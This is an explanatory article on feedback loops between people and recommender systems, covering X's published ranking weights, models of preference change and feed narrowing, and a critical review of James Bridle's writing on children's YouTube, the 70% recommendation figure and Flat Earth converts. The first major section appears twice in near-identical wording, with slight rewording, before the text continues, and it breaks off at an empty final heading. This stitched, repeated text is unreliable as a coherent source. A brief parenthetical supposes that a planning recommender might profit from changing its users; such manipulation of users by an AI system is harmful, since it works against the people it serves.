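# Feedback Loops Between People and Recommender Systems

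## How recommenders learn from people and how people respond

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user of a service, such as videos on YouTube, posts on Facebook or X, songs in a music player, or products in an online shop. Amazon built the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Before that, a user's feed (the list of items on the screen) mostly showed what the accounts they followed had posted or shared, newest first. Recommenders now choose nearly everything in the feed on TikTok, and increasingly on other platforms too.

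Recommender systems record what people watch, click and share, and use that record to choose what to show them next. What people see affects what they do, so a recommender learns partly from its own effects. This cycle is called a feedback loop. James Bridle, writing about children's YouTube in *New Dark Age* (2018), called it an "almost completely hidden matrix of interactions between desires and rewards". Parts of it are less hidden now that X has published much of the code behind its main feed, so most of the detail below comes from X.

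### One turn of the cycle

Examining every item for every user would take too much computation, so the cycle begins with retrieval, a fast, rough search that narrows the items to a shortlist. In X's 2023 code, the shortlist held about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). In the 2025 version, it held about 1,700, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). To find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, the current system converts each user's history and each post into a list of numbers, then finds the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

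Next a statistical model estimates, for every post on the shortlist, how likely this user is to take each of several actions. X (2026) names fifteen in the notes to its May 2026 code, among them liking, replying, reposting and lingering, but also muting the author and reporting the post. The general word for such recorded behaviour is engagement. The system then combines the estimates into a single score:

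score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Muting, blocking and reporting carry negative weights. Facebook has used a similar sum over likes, reactions, comments and reshares, while YouTube mainly uses expected watch time.

The weights can change which post ranks higher. In the 2023 code, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying. Its score is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135, or 0.205. A second post with a 20% chance of a like, the same chance of a repost and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.147. The first post ranks higher because it is more likely to get a reply. In August 2026, X published new weights in which a reply counts 5.0. Changing only that weight makes the scores 0.12 and 0.13, so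 the second post now ranks higher, even though the user and the posts are the same. Li and Gao distinguish predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, from deciding how much it is worth, which is the platform's judgement.

The system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones. It also removes posts the user has already seen and lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so that no one author crowds the feed. In the August 2026 code, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial reading of the repository.

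The platform then logs what the user does, including scrolling past. Most of the logged behaviour takes little or no thought. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained on watches rather than thumbs-up ratings or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more watches. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. Even with this much data, predictions about any one choice are surprisingly inaccurate: on most platforms a user engages with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are much more accurate in the aggregate.

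The logged behaviour feeds back into the system at two speeds. X's model takes the user's recent history as an input, so a few likes can alter the next feed while the model stays the same. The slower route is retraining, in which engineers update the model on behaviour recorded since its last version, including behaviour that the model's own choices produced. Outsiders could not work out from the 2025 code how strong the resulting loop is at X. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in that code where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out.

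### Four ways to respond

People can simply consume what the feed offers. When they do, a change in exposure (what the system shows a user, whether or not they watch it) changes their behaviour but may not change what they want. For example, someone who watches more cooking videos in a week when the feed contains more of them may not have become fonder of cooking.

They can also come to want something different. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, looked through experimental psychology for ways in which this might happen. One is the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In an experiment with pictures of fictitious products, each additional viewing raised people's rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention to the product's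 unfamiliarity, the gain shrank to 0.03. The paper's model of the effect moves a person's preferences a fixed fraction γ of the remaining distance towards each item they see:

new preference = old preference + γ × (item − old preference)

If γ is 0.1, showing the same item ten times closes about 65% of the gap. Another mechanism is conditioning, in which people turn towards content that was better than they expected and away from content that was worse. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that these equations fit the users of any real platform, and the experiments behind them are mostly short and artificial. Those experiments make preference change plausible, but they do not show that feeds cause much of it.

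Users may try to steer their feed by pressing "not interested", searching for a topic to get more of it, or hurrying past a video they would have liked to finish. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that predicted negative feedback had a high weight in Twitter's published formula, so users could improve their feed by spending a little time teaching it what they did not want. The system logs these clicks like any others, although they are closer to instructions than to choices.

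Creators, the people who make or post the items, respond by making what the ranking rewards. Misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread on YouTube while it ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, until it switched to watch time in 2012. On TikTok, clips under 15 seconds continued to dominate after the company lifted its limit on length, probably because watching a video to the end is a strong signal there. Creators have a strong incentive to respond this way because, as Narayanan explains, a post that is 10% more engaging than another can get a hundred times the reach as the ranking compounds the difference. Their response changes the pool of items from which the next shortlist is drawn, so it also affects viewers whose own behaviour played no part in it. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) criticise most simulators used to develop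 recommenders for treating the available content as fixed.

### What behaviour can and cannot tell about preference

A preference here means what a person wants or values. The system never observes it. Dean and colleagues treat clicks and watch time as a viewer's outputs, and preferences as part of an internal state that has to be inferred from those outputs. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed" and those people report when asked "stated". Recommenders work almost entirely with revealed preferences.

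The inference is doubtful for several reasons. People can choose only from what they are shown, and they pay more attention to the top of a feed, so a click partly reflects an item's position. Quick reactions also differ from considered ones. Narayanan gives the example of a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor does not look like her idea of a medical expert, then lingers on an angry video that she later regrets watching. A person may also reply to a post because it infuriates them.

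Researchers have begun to measure how far this pulls a feed away from what people say they value. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They then compared each person's ranked feed with the feed of accounts they had chosen to follow. Posts that conflicted with the user's values were more likely to gain a place in the ranked feed than posts that matched them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, in which people set weights on the values they wanted to see. The resulting feeds differed substantially from those ranked by engagement.

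I would not conclude from this that the survey answers are the real preferences and the clicks are noise.

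## How recommenders learn from people and how people respond

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user of a service, such as videos on YouTube, posts on Facebook or X, songs in a music player, or products in an online shop. Amazon built the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s (Arvind Narayanan, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, 2023). Before that, a user's feed (the ordered list of items they see) mostly contained posts and reposts from accounts they followed, newest first. Software now picks nearly everything in the feed on TikTok, and increasingly on other platforms.

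Recommender systems record what people watch, click and share, and use that record to determine what people see next. What people see affects what they do, so a recommender learns partly from its own effects. This cycle is a feedback loop. James Bridle, writing about children's YouTube in *New Dark Age* (2018), called it an "almost completely hidden matrix of interactions between desires and rewards". Parts of it are less hidden now because X has published much of the code behind its main feed, so most of the detail below is about X.

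### One turn of the cycle

Examining every item for every user would take too much computation, so the cycle begins with retrieval, a fast, rough search that narrows the items to a shortlist. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) report that X's 2023 code shortlisted about 1,500 posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. The 2025 version, which Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, shortlisted about 1,700. To find posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, X's current system converts each user's history and each post into a list of numbers and looks for the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

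Next a statistical model estimates, for every post on the shortlist, how likely this user is to take each of several actions. X (2026) names fifteen in the notes to its May 2026 code, among them liking, replying, reposting and lingering, but also muting the author and reporting the post. The general word for such recorded behaviour is engagement. The system then combines the estimates into a single score:

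score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Muting, blocking and reporting have negative weights. Facebook has used a similar sum over likes, reactions, comments and reshares, while YouTube relies mainly on expected watch time.

The weights can change which post ranks higher. In the 2023 code, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying. The post's score is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135, or 0.205. A second post with a 20% chance of a like, the same chance of a repost and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.147. The first post ranks higher because it is more likely to get a reply. In August 2026, X published new weights in which a reply counts 5.0. With that change alone, the scores become 0.12 and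 0.13, and the second post ranks higher. Li and Gao distinguish between predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, and deciding what the reaction is worth, which is a judgement the platform makes.

The system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones. It also removes posts the user has already seen and lowers the scores of posts from authors who would otherwise crowd the feed. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial reading of the repository, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score in the August 2026 code, and the third keeps about 44%.

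Then the user does something, or scrolls past, and the platform logs it. Most of what it logs is behaviour that takes little or no thought. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on watches rather than thumbs-up ratings or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more watches. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. Even with all this data, platforms predict any one choice surprisingly poorly, though their predictions are much better in the aggregate. On most platforms a user engages with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

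The logged behaviour re-enters the system at two speeds. X's model takes the user's recent history as an input, so a few likes can alter the next feed while the model stays the same. Retraining is slower, because engineers update the model on behaviour recorded since its last version, including behaviour that the model's own choices produced. Outsiders could not work out from the 2025 code how strong the resulting loop is at X. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in that code where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out.

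### Four ways to respond

People can respond to a feed by consuming what it offers. Exposure is what the system shows a user, whether or not they watch it. When exposure changes, behaviour can change with it, even though the person's wants may stay the same. Someone who watches more cooking videos in a week when the feed has more of them has not necessarily become fonder of cooking.

They can also come to want something different. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, looked through experimental psychology for ways in which this might happen. One is the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In an experiment with pictures of fictitious products, each additional viewing raised people's rating of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the display drew attention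 to the product's unfamiliarity, the gain shrank to 0.03. The paper's model of the effect moves a person's preferences a fixed fraction γ of the remaining distance towards each item they see:

new preference = old preference + γ × (item − old preference)

If γ is 0.1, ten showings of the same item close about 65% of the gap. Another mechanism is conditioning, in which people turn towards content that was better than they expected and away from content that was worse. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that these equations fit the users of any real platform, and much of the laboratory work on mere exposure uses meaningless stimuli. The laboratory work makes preference change plausible, but it does not show that feeds cause much of it.

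A user may deliberately steer their feed by pressing "not interested", searching for a topic to get more of it, or hurrying past a video they would have liked to finish. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that the formula Twitter published gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, so a user could improve their feed by spending a little time teaching it what they did not want. A click made for this purpose is closer to an instruction than to a choice, but the system logs it like any other click.

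Creators, the people who make or post the items, respond by making what the ranking rewards. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and clickbait thumbnails spread. The company then switched to watch time. On TikTok, clips under 15 seconds continued to dominate after the company lifted its limit on length, possibly because watching a video to the end is a strong signal there. The incentive is strong because the ranking compounds small differences in engagement. Narayanan explains that a post 10% more engaging than another might get a hundred times the reach. Creators' responses change the pool of items from which the next shortlist is drawn, so they also affect viewers whose own behaviour played no part in the change. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) criticize most simulators of recommendation for treating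 the available content as fixed.

### What behaviour can tell about preference

A preference here means what a person wants or values, which the system never observes. Dean and colleagues treat clicks and watch time as a viewer's outputs, and preferences as part of an internal state that has to be inferred from those outputs. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed" and those people report when asked "stated". Recommenders work almost entirely with revealed preferences.

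There are good reasons to doubt that people's behavior shows what they want. People can choose only from what they are shown, and they pay more attention to the top of a feed, so a click partly reflects an item's position. Quick reactions also differ from considered ones. Narayanan gives the example of a TikTok user who swipes past a medical expert's reminder about flu shots because the speaker does not look like an expert, then lingers on an angry video and later regrets it. People may also reply to a post because it infuriates them.

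Researchers have begun to measure how far ranked feeds depart from what people say they value. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism, and compared each user's ranked feed with the feed of accounts they followed. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to gain a place in the ranked feed than posts that matched them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 participants, in which people set weights on the values they wanted to see. The resulting feeds diverged substantially from those ranked by engagement.

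We can't assume that survey answers are the true preferences and clicks are noise. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people misreport what they want and that the wording of a question can sway them. They also cite a formal result that nobody can work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how rationally the person pursues it, unless they add assumptions. This limits what any platform can learn from its logs. Dwelling on the angry video could express a taste for anger or a lapse of self-control, and more observations of the same kind would not settle which.

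Preferences influence behaviour, but people also often come to like something after doing it, so a system that changes behaviour may change preferences as a by-product. Franklin and colleagues consider it evident that tailored recommendations change what people do, but less evident that they change what people want.

### Narrowing without a change of taste

A feedback loop is self-reinforcing when a change in one round produces a further change in the same direction in the next, and self-correcting when it produces a change in the opposite direction. A self-reinforcing loop can transform a feed even if the viewer's taste stays the same.

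Suppose a viewer watches, on average, 55% of the videos a feed offers on topic A and 45% of those on topic B. These rates never change. The first feed is half A and half B, and each later feed matches the shares of A and B in what the viewer watched in the round before. If each feed has 100 videos, the viewer watches an average of 27.5 of the first 50 on A and 22.5 of the first 50 on B. A makes up 55% of the videos watched, so the next feed is 55% A. From that feed, the viewer watches an average of 30.25 videos on A and 20.25 on B, so A makes up 59.9% of the third feed, and by the same calculation 64.6% of the fourth. Each update multiplies the ratio of A to B by 55/45. After ten updates, the ratio is (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, and A fills about 88% of the feed.

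The feed has narrowed even though the viewer's taste has not changed. The system counts watches but ignores how often it showed each topic, so A scores higher just for being shown more. If the system divided watches by showings, it would get rates of 55% for A and 45% for the other topic every time, and a feed that matched those rates would stay at 55% A. Better measurement does not guarantee variety, however, because a system that ranked strictly by watch rate would immediately fill every slot with A. The same viewer with the same taste can get a feed that is 55%, 88% or 100% A, depending on the rule.

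Boredom works against this narrowing. In experiments, pleasure fades quickly with repetition, an effect called hedonic adaptation. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute in. We can add boredom to the example by lowering the viewer's rate for A by one point, and raising the rate for B by one, for every two percentage points by which A's share of the feed exceeds half. A's share now goes from 50% to 55%, 57.5% and 58.7%, and settles at 60%, where the viewer is equally ready to watch either. The viewer's wants do shift here, at least for a while, and the feed narrows far less than it did when they were fixed.

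Dean and colleagues give an even simpler model of boredom, in which watch time equals a video's quality multiplied by the viewer's attention. Attention in the next round is half its present level plus the quality of the video just shown. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2, whatever the viewer's initial attention. If quality then drops to 0.5 and stays there, watch time falls to 1, then 0.75, then 0.625, and approaches 0.5. The decline gives the system a reason to change what it shows, but someone who saw only the watch times could easily conclude that the videos were getting worse, even though they were all equally dull.

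Taste can of course move in the reinforcing direction too. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, model a recommender that assumes fixed preferences while its users drift towards whatever it recommends. The more it relies on known favourites and the less it tries out other items, the more it can polarise its users. The drift is an assumption of the model, though, and audits of real systems have not found the strong polarisation that theories of this kind imply, as Curmei and colleagues noted in 2022. (Systems that plan several steps ahead raise a further possibility, that changing the user might pay.)

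A second viewer's taste for A might really grow from an even split to 88%, with a feed that tracks it accurately. This viewer can receive exactly the same sequence of feeds as the first. The main difficulty in the evidence on real platforms is telling two such viewers apart, and so distinguishing narrowing from preference change. They differ in how often they watch A when it is offered, a rate that stays at 55% for the first viewer and rises to 88% for the second. Computing that rate requires a record of the videos each viewer was offered but ignored, which a list of watched videos lacks. Even the rate can mislead, because it also rises when videos on A move to the top of the feed, when creators get better at making them, or when the viewer clicks on purpose to steer the feed. A comparison group whose feed had stayed the same would help a great deal, but platforms adapt to everyone at once,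 and *Social Physics* (2026) observes that there is often no untreated control group.

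## James Bridle's account of children's YouTube

James Bridle, a writer and artist who works on technology, published *Something Is Wrong On the Internet* in November 2017, an essay about the videos that small children were finding on YouTube, many of them repetitive and some violent. Bridle argued that the way YouTube recommended and paid for videos would produce strange ones in bulk even if nobody set out to make them. Newspapers had already reported on disturbing videos that got past YouTube's filters, but Bridle thought they missed this mechanism by treating the videos as a failure of moderation. Bridle reworked the essay as "Concurrency", chapter 9 of *New Dark Age* (2018), and returned to the subject in *The Great Distractor* (2021), an essay comparing YouTube with earlier children's television.

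### From one replayed video to millions of copies

The loop starts when a child rewatches a video. One video that Bridle describes shows a pair of hands opening a dozen chocolate eggs to reveal the toys inside. It lasts seven minutes and had 26 million views. Videos of people unwrapping phones and games consoles had long been common online, and the format spread to toys around 2013. Children replayed these "surprise egg" videos the way earlier generations wore out tapes of Disney films. The content seemed to matter less to younger children.

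YouTube's recommender treats a child's replays as a sign of demand and offers more of the same. The child needs no account, because YouTube can recognise a returning device and build a profile from what happens on it. Bridle pictures a three-year-old hitting a parent's iPad with a fist. With autoplay on, the next recommended video starts automatically, so viewing can continue without anyone choosing a video.

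Google places advertisements around and inside the videos and usually pays creators a rate per thousand views. Bridle uses the pop song "Gangnam Style" as a benchmark. It earned $8 million from its first 1.23 billion views, or about 0.65 cents a view. At that rate the egg video would have earned about $169,000, although rates vary a great deal. One child who plays a video ten times brings in about as much as ten people who play it once, which makes small children an attractive audience.

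Other creators copy whatever makes money. One channel devoted to surprise eggs and toys had 4,426 videos and just under six billion views, according to an article Bridle quotes. One of its titles begins "Surprise Play Doh Eggs Peppa Pig Stamper Cars Pocoyo Minecraft Smurfs". Bridle thinks the creators wrote such titles, which are gibberish to a parent, for the software. Each extra keyword gives the video another chance to appear in a search or to play after something popular.

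The recommender can then suggest the copies too, and YouTube displays them in the same format as the originals. When Bridle searched for the British cartoon *Peppa Pig*, almost all the results on the first page came from the official channel. Later results included pirated episodes, and videos of people acting out episodes with toys under the episodes' own titles. A child who watches any of these adds to the recorded demand for the theme.

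The Finger Family song shows how far the copying can go. It is a nursery rhyme in which each finger is a member of a family. A user called Leehosok uploaded a version with finger puppets in 2007, and by late 2017 Bridle counted at least 17 million versions on YouTube. One, on the channel ChuChu, had half a billion views. The song is easy to copy because a simple program can put any character or object on the fingers of an animated hand.

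### "Impersonating the machine"

Human performers made the same kind of video. Bounce Patrol, a group of children's entertainers from Melbourne, had almost two million subscribers in 2017 and posted about one professionally produced video a week. Its titles included "Australian Animals Finger Family Song" and "Batman Finger Family Song". Bridle finds the sight of adults acting out strings of keywords weird, but does not accuse the group of anything. In the book, Bridle concludes that "even if you're a human, you end up impersonating the machine". In 2021, when Bounce Patrol had 16.4 million subscribers, Bridle compared such creators to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden in its cabinet.

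A group like Bounce Patrol, which depends on views, can see which themes get them, so YouTube didn't have to ask it for a song about safari animals. If a group follows that signal closely enough, its titles will look much like those of a program that shuffles popular keywords. *Search & discovery tips* tells creators that YouTube's system "has no opinion about what type of video you make" and ranks videos by performance and by each viewer's history. This is compatible with Bridle's argument, because a system that ranks videos this way will still promote egg videos for as long as children replay them.

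Bridle's clearest example of recombination is a video whose title begins "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs" and also mentions learning colours, the Finger Family and nursery rhymes. The Finger Family song plays while characters from Disney's *Aladdin* swap heads and bodies. Agnes, a girl from a different studio's film, cheers when a head matches its body and cries when it doesn't. Bridle guesses that somebody once made a harmless original, that it amused enough children to climb the rankings, and that other creators then began reusing its keywords and images.

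A nastier example in the chapter involves Peppa Pig. In an official episode, she visits a kindly dentist. In a version that appeared high in the results for "peppa pig dentist", she screams as her teeth are bloodily removed, then turns into a series of Iron Man robots and does a dance from the "Learn Colours" videos. The first half looks like a prank and the second like automated recombination. In 2017 Bridle half hoped that trolls had made the whole video, but doubted it. In the book, Bridle argues that such videos can't be explained by trolls alone, or by automation, human actors following an algorithm's logic, or algorithms responding to other algorithms. Bridle calls the whole "a vast and almost completely hidden matrix of interactions between desires and rewards", between technologies and audiences, and between tropes and masks. Bridle accepts that trolls and automation are both involved,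 but how they combine in any one video is hidden.

This is why Bridle finds it hard to say who is responsible for the videos. After the essay came out, strangers wrote to Bridle blaming a gang of paedophiles, a single company, a rogue AI or a foreign state. Bridle found most of these theories convincing for some of the videos, but none for all of them. Although Bridle can't say who made the videos, Bridle writes that the owners of the platforms that pay for them have "an absolute responsibility" to deal with the abuse.

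Bridle doubts that YouTube's owners can control the system. In the chapter, they assert that no controls are possible without collapsing the entire system, and in 2021 they called Google's later limits on advertising revenue from children's content "woefully insufficient". The assertion is too strong. YouTube says it first built classifiers to keep racy or violent videos out of recommendations in 2011, so it could exercise some control. But Bridle still found the Peppa videos six years later, which suggests that the control was poor.

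### What Bridle saw and what they inferred

Bridle saw videos, titles, channel pages and view counters. This is good evidence that imitation was common and that disturbing versions of familiar cartoons were easy to find. We can't infer from it what share of children's viewing these versions made up, because Bridle followed links and searches instead of drawing a sample.

Both videos that Bridle examines most closely appeared in searches. "Wrong Heads" ranked high for "finger family" in a private browser window, which Bridle used so that earlier searches would not affect the results. But a private window also removes the viewing history that is supposed to drive the loop. The test therefore showed what YouTube's search returned for an unknown user, which may differ from what its recommender had learned to suggest to a toddler.

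Bridle's large figures are also uncertain. Bridle doesn't explain how the 17 million Finger Family videos were counted. The figure of ten million surprise-egg videos, from the 2018 TED talk *The nightmare videos of children's YouTube*, is the total displayed on YouTube's search page, which includes anything the search matches. Bridle also warns that bots (automated programs) made many of the videos, watched them and commented on them, and that real children inflated the view counts further by replaying videos. A billion views could therefore come from far fewer than a billion children. If the recommender also recorded the bots' views, some of the demand that creators were chasing came from bots rather than children.

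Bridle also infers that a machine made "Wrong Heads", and thinks the title alone confirms it. But Bounce Patrol's titles have the same form, and people performed those songs. The channel behind "Wrong Heads" had only 170 subscribers and very low view counts, so it had gained little from the feedback loop. Bridle answers that thousands of such channels add up. That could be right, but the video is still weak evidence of what the ranking rewarded, and mainly illustrates what a creator hoped it would reward.

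Bridle's account includes no measure of what children want. A child may replay a video out of fondness or habit, because autoplay is on, or because a parent wants half an hour's peace. One of Bridle's own examples shows how attention can differ from preference. One morning in 1965, Lloyd Morrisett, vice-president of the Carnegie Corporation, found his three-year-old daughter engrossed in the television test pattern, half an hour before the networks began to broadcast. It would be odd to infer from her attention that she liked test patterns.

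Bridle also has no evidence that YouTube changed children's tastes. Their discussion of *Teletubbies*, a British series for toddlers that began in 1997, suggests that the taste for repetition came before YouTube. The programme repeated whole sections, and its audience delighted in this and called out for more. A simpler reading of Bridle's material is that the recommender detected this taste and creators then catered to it on a scale that television never had.

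Bridle had no access to the ranking system, and describes it as grouping videos largely by title and tag. Quartz's summary of a 2016 paper by Google engineers put more weight on people's search and viewing history, how long they watched, and what others with similar tastes were watching. The keyword-stuffed titles are evidence of what creators believed about the ranking, and that belief would be enough to explain them even if it were wrong.

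The lack of access also leaves open whether the demand for the videos comes from viewers or from the recommendation algorithm. In the book, the performers take their cues from a computer fed on "the demands of a billion hyperactive toddlers", but in 2021 Bridle wrote that the demand came from the algorithm and not from the viewers. View counts are consistent with both accounts. If the algorithm's ranking rule is behind the videos, changing it should change what people make, but if toddlers' tastes are behind them, a new rule would run into the same tastes.

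The feedback loop explains why the videos are so similar better than it explains why some are violent. Copying a popular theme produces more of that theme, but someone first has to introduce a violent idea, such as Peppa Pig drinking bleach, and viewers have to reward it. Bridle attributes the violence partly to parodists and trolls and partly to the internet's tendency to amplify latent desires, but never compares view counts for violent and harmless versions. Bridle's claim that the videos cause "real and probably lasting damage" rests on press coverage and on parents who described frightened children. Those reports are a reason to worry, but they can't establish how common or how lasting the harm was.

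### The 70% figure

In 2021 Bridle added that YouTube's recommendation engine selects 70% of the videos its users watch, and so "YouTube decides what most people watch." Bridle's source is a report by the technology site CNET from CES, a trade show, in January 2018, where YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, spoke on a panel. CNET wrote that recommendations account for more than 70% "of the time you spend watching", which is a share of time rather than of videos. VideoNuze reposted the report under its original headline, *YouTube's AI is the puppet master over most of what you watch*. CBS News carried it as *CES: YouTube's AI is the puppetmaster over what you watch*, but gave the figure as 75%. Mohan also gave the 70% figure to Cheddar, and contrasted it with YouTube's early years, when people used the site as a search engine.

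A share of viewing time can be very different from a share of videos. Suppose someone searches for and watches nine two-minute clips, then watches one recommended 42-minute film. Recommendations account for 42 of the 60 minutes, or 70%, but only one of the ten videos.

More importantly, the figure measures how people reached the videos, not what they would have watched without recommendations. YouTube explained in 2021 that its recommendations appear mainly in the "Up Next" panel and on the home page, where they are mixed with videos from channels the user subscribes to. Someone who opens the app to find a favourite channel's new video and taps it on the home page may count as following a recommendation, even though they would otherwise have searched for the video. To find out how much recommendations change what people watch, YouTube would have to withhold them from some viewers and see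 what those viewers watched instead.

The number also covers all of YouTube, so it can't show how children in particular found their videos. It does show that, by the company's own account, recommendations were the main way people found videos to watch in 2018. That is enough for Bridle's argument about creators, because if most watching starts from a recommendation, people who make videos for a living have a strong reason to make what the system recommends.

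### The Flat Earth conference

In 2021 Bridle also added that at "the first Flat Earth Conference", in Denver in 2018, every attendee whom researchers questioned had come to believe the earth was flat through videos that YouTube had actively recommended. Bridle cites *Differential susceptibility to misleading flat earth arguments on youtube*, by Landrum, Olshansky and Richards, which reports an experiment on regular YouTube users. The conference claim seems to come from separate interviews by the same group, at Texas Tech University.

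The group interviewed 30 people at two conferences, in Raleigh in 2017 and in Denver in 2018, according to the Guardian report that the South China Morning Post ran as *YouTube blamed for rise in number of 'Flat Earthers'*. All but one said they had changed their minds after watching videos on YouTube, and the exception had heard about the idea from relatives who had seen it there. Bridle is therefore nearly right about YouTube's role as a host, but overstates what the group found about recommendation. Most of the interviewees had been watching videos about other conspiracies when YouTube offered them one about the flat Earth. Some had gone online to find evidence against the theory, according to HotHardware's *Researchers Find YouTube Is Heavily Influencing Evidence-Challenged Flat Earthers*.

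The flat-Earth movement's first videos were on YouTube. Alex Olshansky, one of the researchers, dates them to 2014 in Krafsur's *But I Saw it on YouTube!* (2019). People converted by a flat-Earth video would probably have found it on YouTube with or without a recommender, so it is easy to confuse the effect of hosting the videos with the effect of recommending them.

A conference of believers also leaves out the people who saw the videos and weren't persuaded, and there must have been many of them. *Third-Person Perceptions and Calls for Censorship of Flat Earth Videos on YouTube* (Landrum and Olshansky, 2020) cites a 2018 poll in which 2% of Americans were certain that the Earth is flat and another few per cent had doubts about its shape. The poll shows that belief remained rare, though one poll can't show whether it had "skyrocketed", as Bridle puts it.

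The experiment Bridle cites studied people outside the movement. The researchers recruited 397 Americans who regularly used YouTube, showed each of them one of four 30-second clips, and asked them to rate how convincing it was from 0 to 100. The clips argued from science, conspiracy, religion or the evidence of the senses. Most people were unpersuaded. Among people inclined to believe in conspiracies, a poorer grasp of science made them more susceptible. Others found the arguments weak however well they understood science. Since the researchers chose the clips, the experiment doesn't show what YouTube recommends. It also can't rule out a slower effect from months of watching, because each person saw only 30 seconds of video.

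*'I think youtube's turning me into a flat earther'* (Matthias, Benn and Harkin, 2025) draws on interviews with four former conspiracy believers. The person quoted in the title had watched YouTube for months and recalled that it "kept pushing these [conspiracy-related] videos at me". But several of their relatives had also died, and they were off work with a lot of time to fill. Other interviewees spoke of loneliness. Matthias and colleagues conclude that recommendations played a significant part but were not the only cause.

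The memories of four people and the interviews with 30 believers make a weaker version of Bridle's claim believable, in which recommendations help to convince some people who are already watching conspiracy videos. They can't establish how often this happens. Researchers have to audit the recommendations themselves to learn whether YouTube generally steers viewers toward such videos.

### The Sesame Street distractor

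The "distractor" in the title of the 2021 essay was a slide projector. In the late 1960s, the Children's Television Workshop was developing *Sesame Street*, an educational series for preschool children, and its psychologist Edward Palmer wanted to know which parts held their attention. Bridle recounts that Palmer put a television showing the programme next to a projector that changed its picture every seven and a half seconds. Observers at the side of the room noted every six and a half seconds what the children were paying attention to, for up to an hour.

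The team kept or cut characters, sketches and whole episodes based on the results. By the time episodes aired, they held the children's attention about 85 to 90% of the time. If a segment scored between 50 and 60%, the team fixed it. Palmer compared the process to natural selection, except that his team could "decide what should survive".

This was also a feedback loop, since what children looked at changed what the Workshop made, and so what children saw next. Palmer's measurements were better than view counts in one respect. A YouTube video's view count depends partly on how often the system has offered it, but children saw each of the Workshop's segments alongside the same kind of competing slides, whether or not similar segments had done well before.

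Bridle contrasts the purposes of *Sesame Street* and YouTube. Child-development experts helped to write a curriculum for *Sesame Street*, and the Workshop paid for research into whether children learned from it. The programme had to hold children's attention to teach them, but that did not determine what it should teach. In Bridle's view, YouTube perfected capturing attention and used it only for profit.

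That description of YouTube's ranking is too simple. YouTube also asks users to rate videos from one to five stars, counts watch time as "valued" only when the viewer gives four or five stars, and trains a model to predict how other viewers would rate videos. These surveys are unlikely to help much with the young children Bridle describes, though, because a three-year-old can't fill one in. Palmer had the same difficulty, since he could measure whether preschoolers were looking, but adults had to decide what was worth showing them.

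*Teletubbies* had no curriculum. Bridle says its makers aimed for good-natured entertainment. Bridle still prefers the programme to most of what they found on YouTube, so an educational aim may matter less than having people who know what is in each programme before children see it. In 2018, users uploaded more than 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Checking all of it in advance would have required more than 24,000 people watching at any given time.

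## Children's videos on YouTube since 2017

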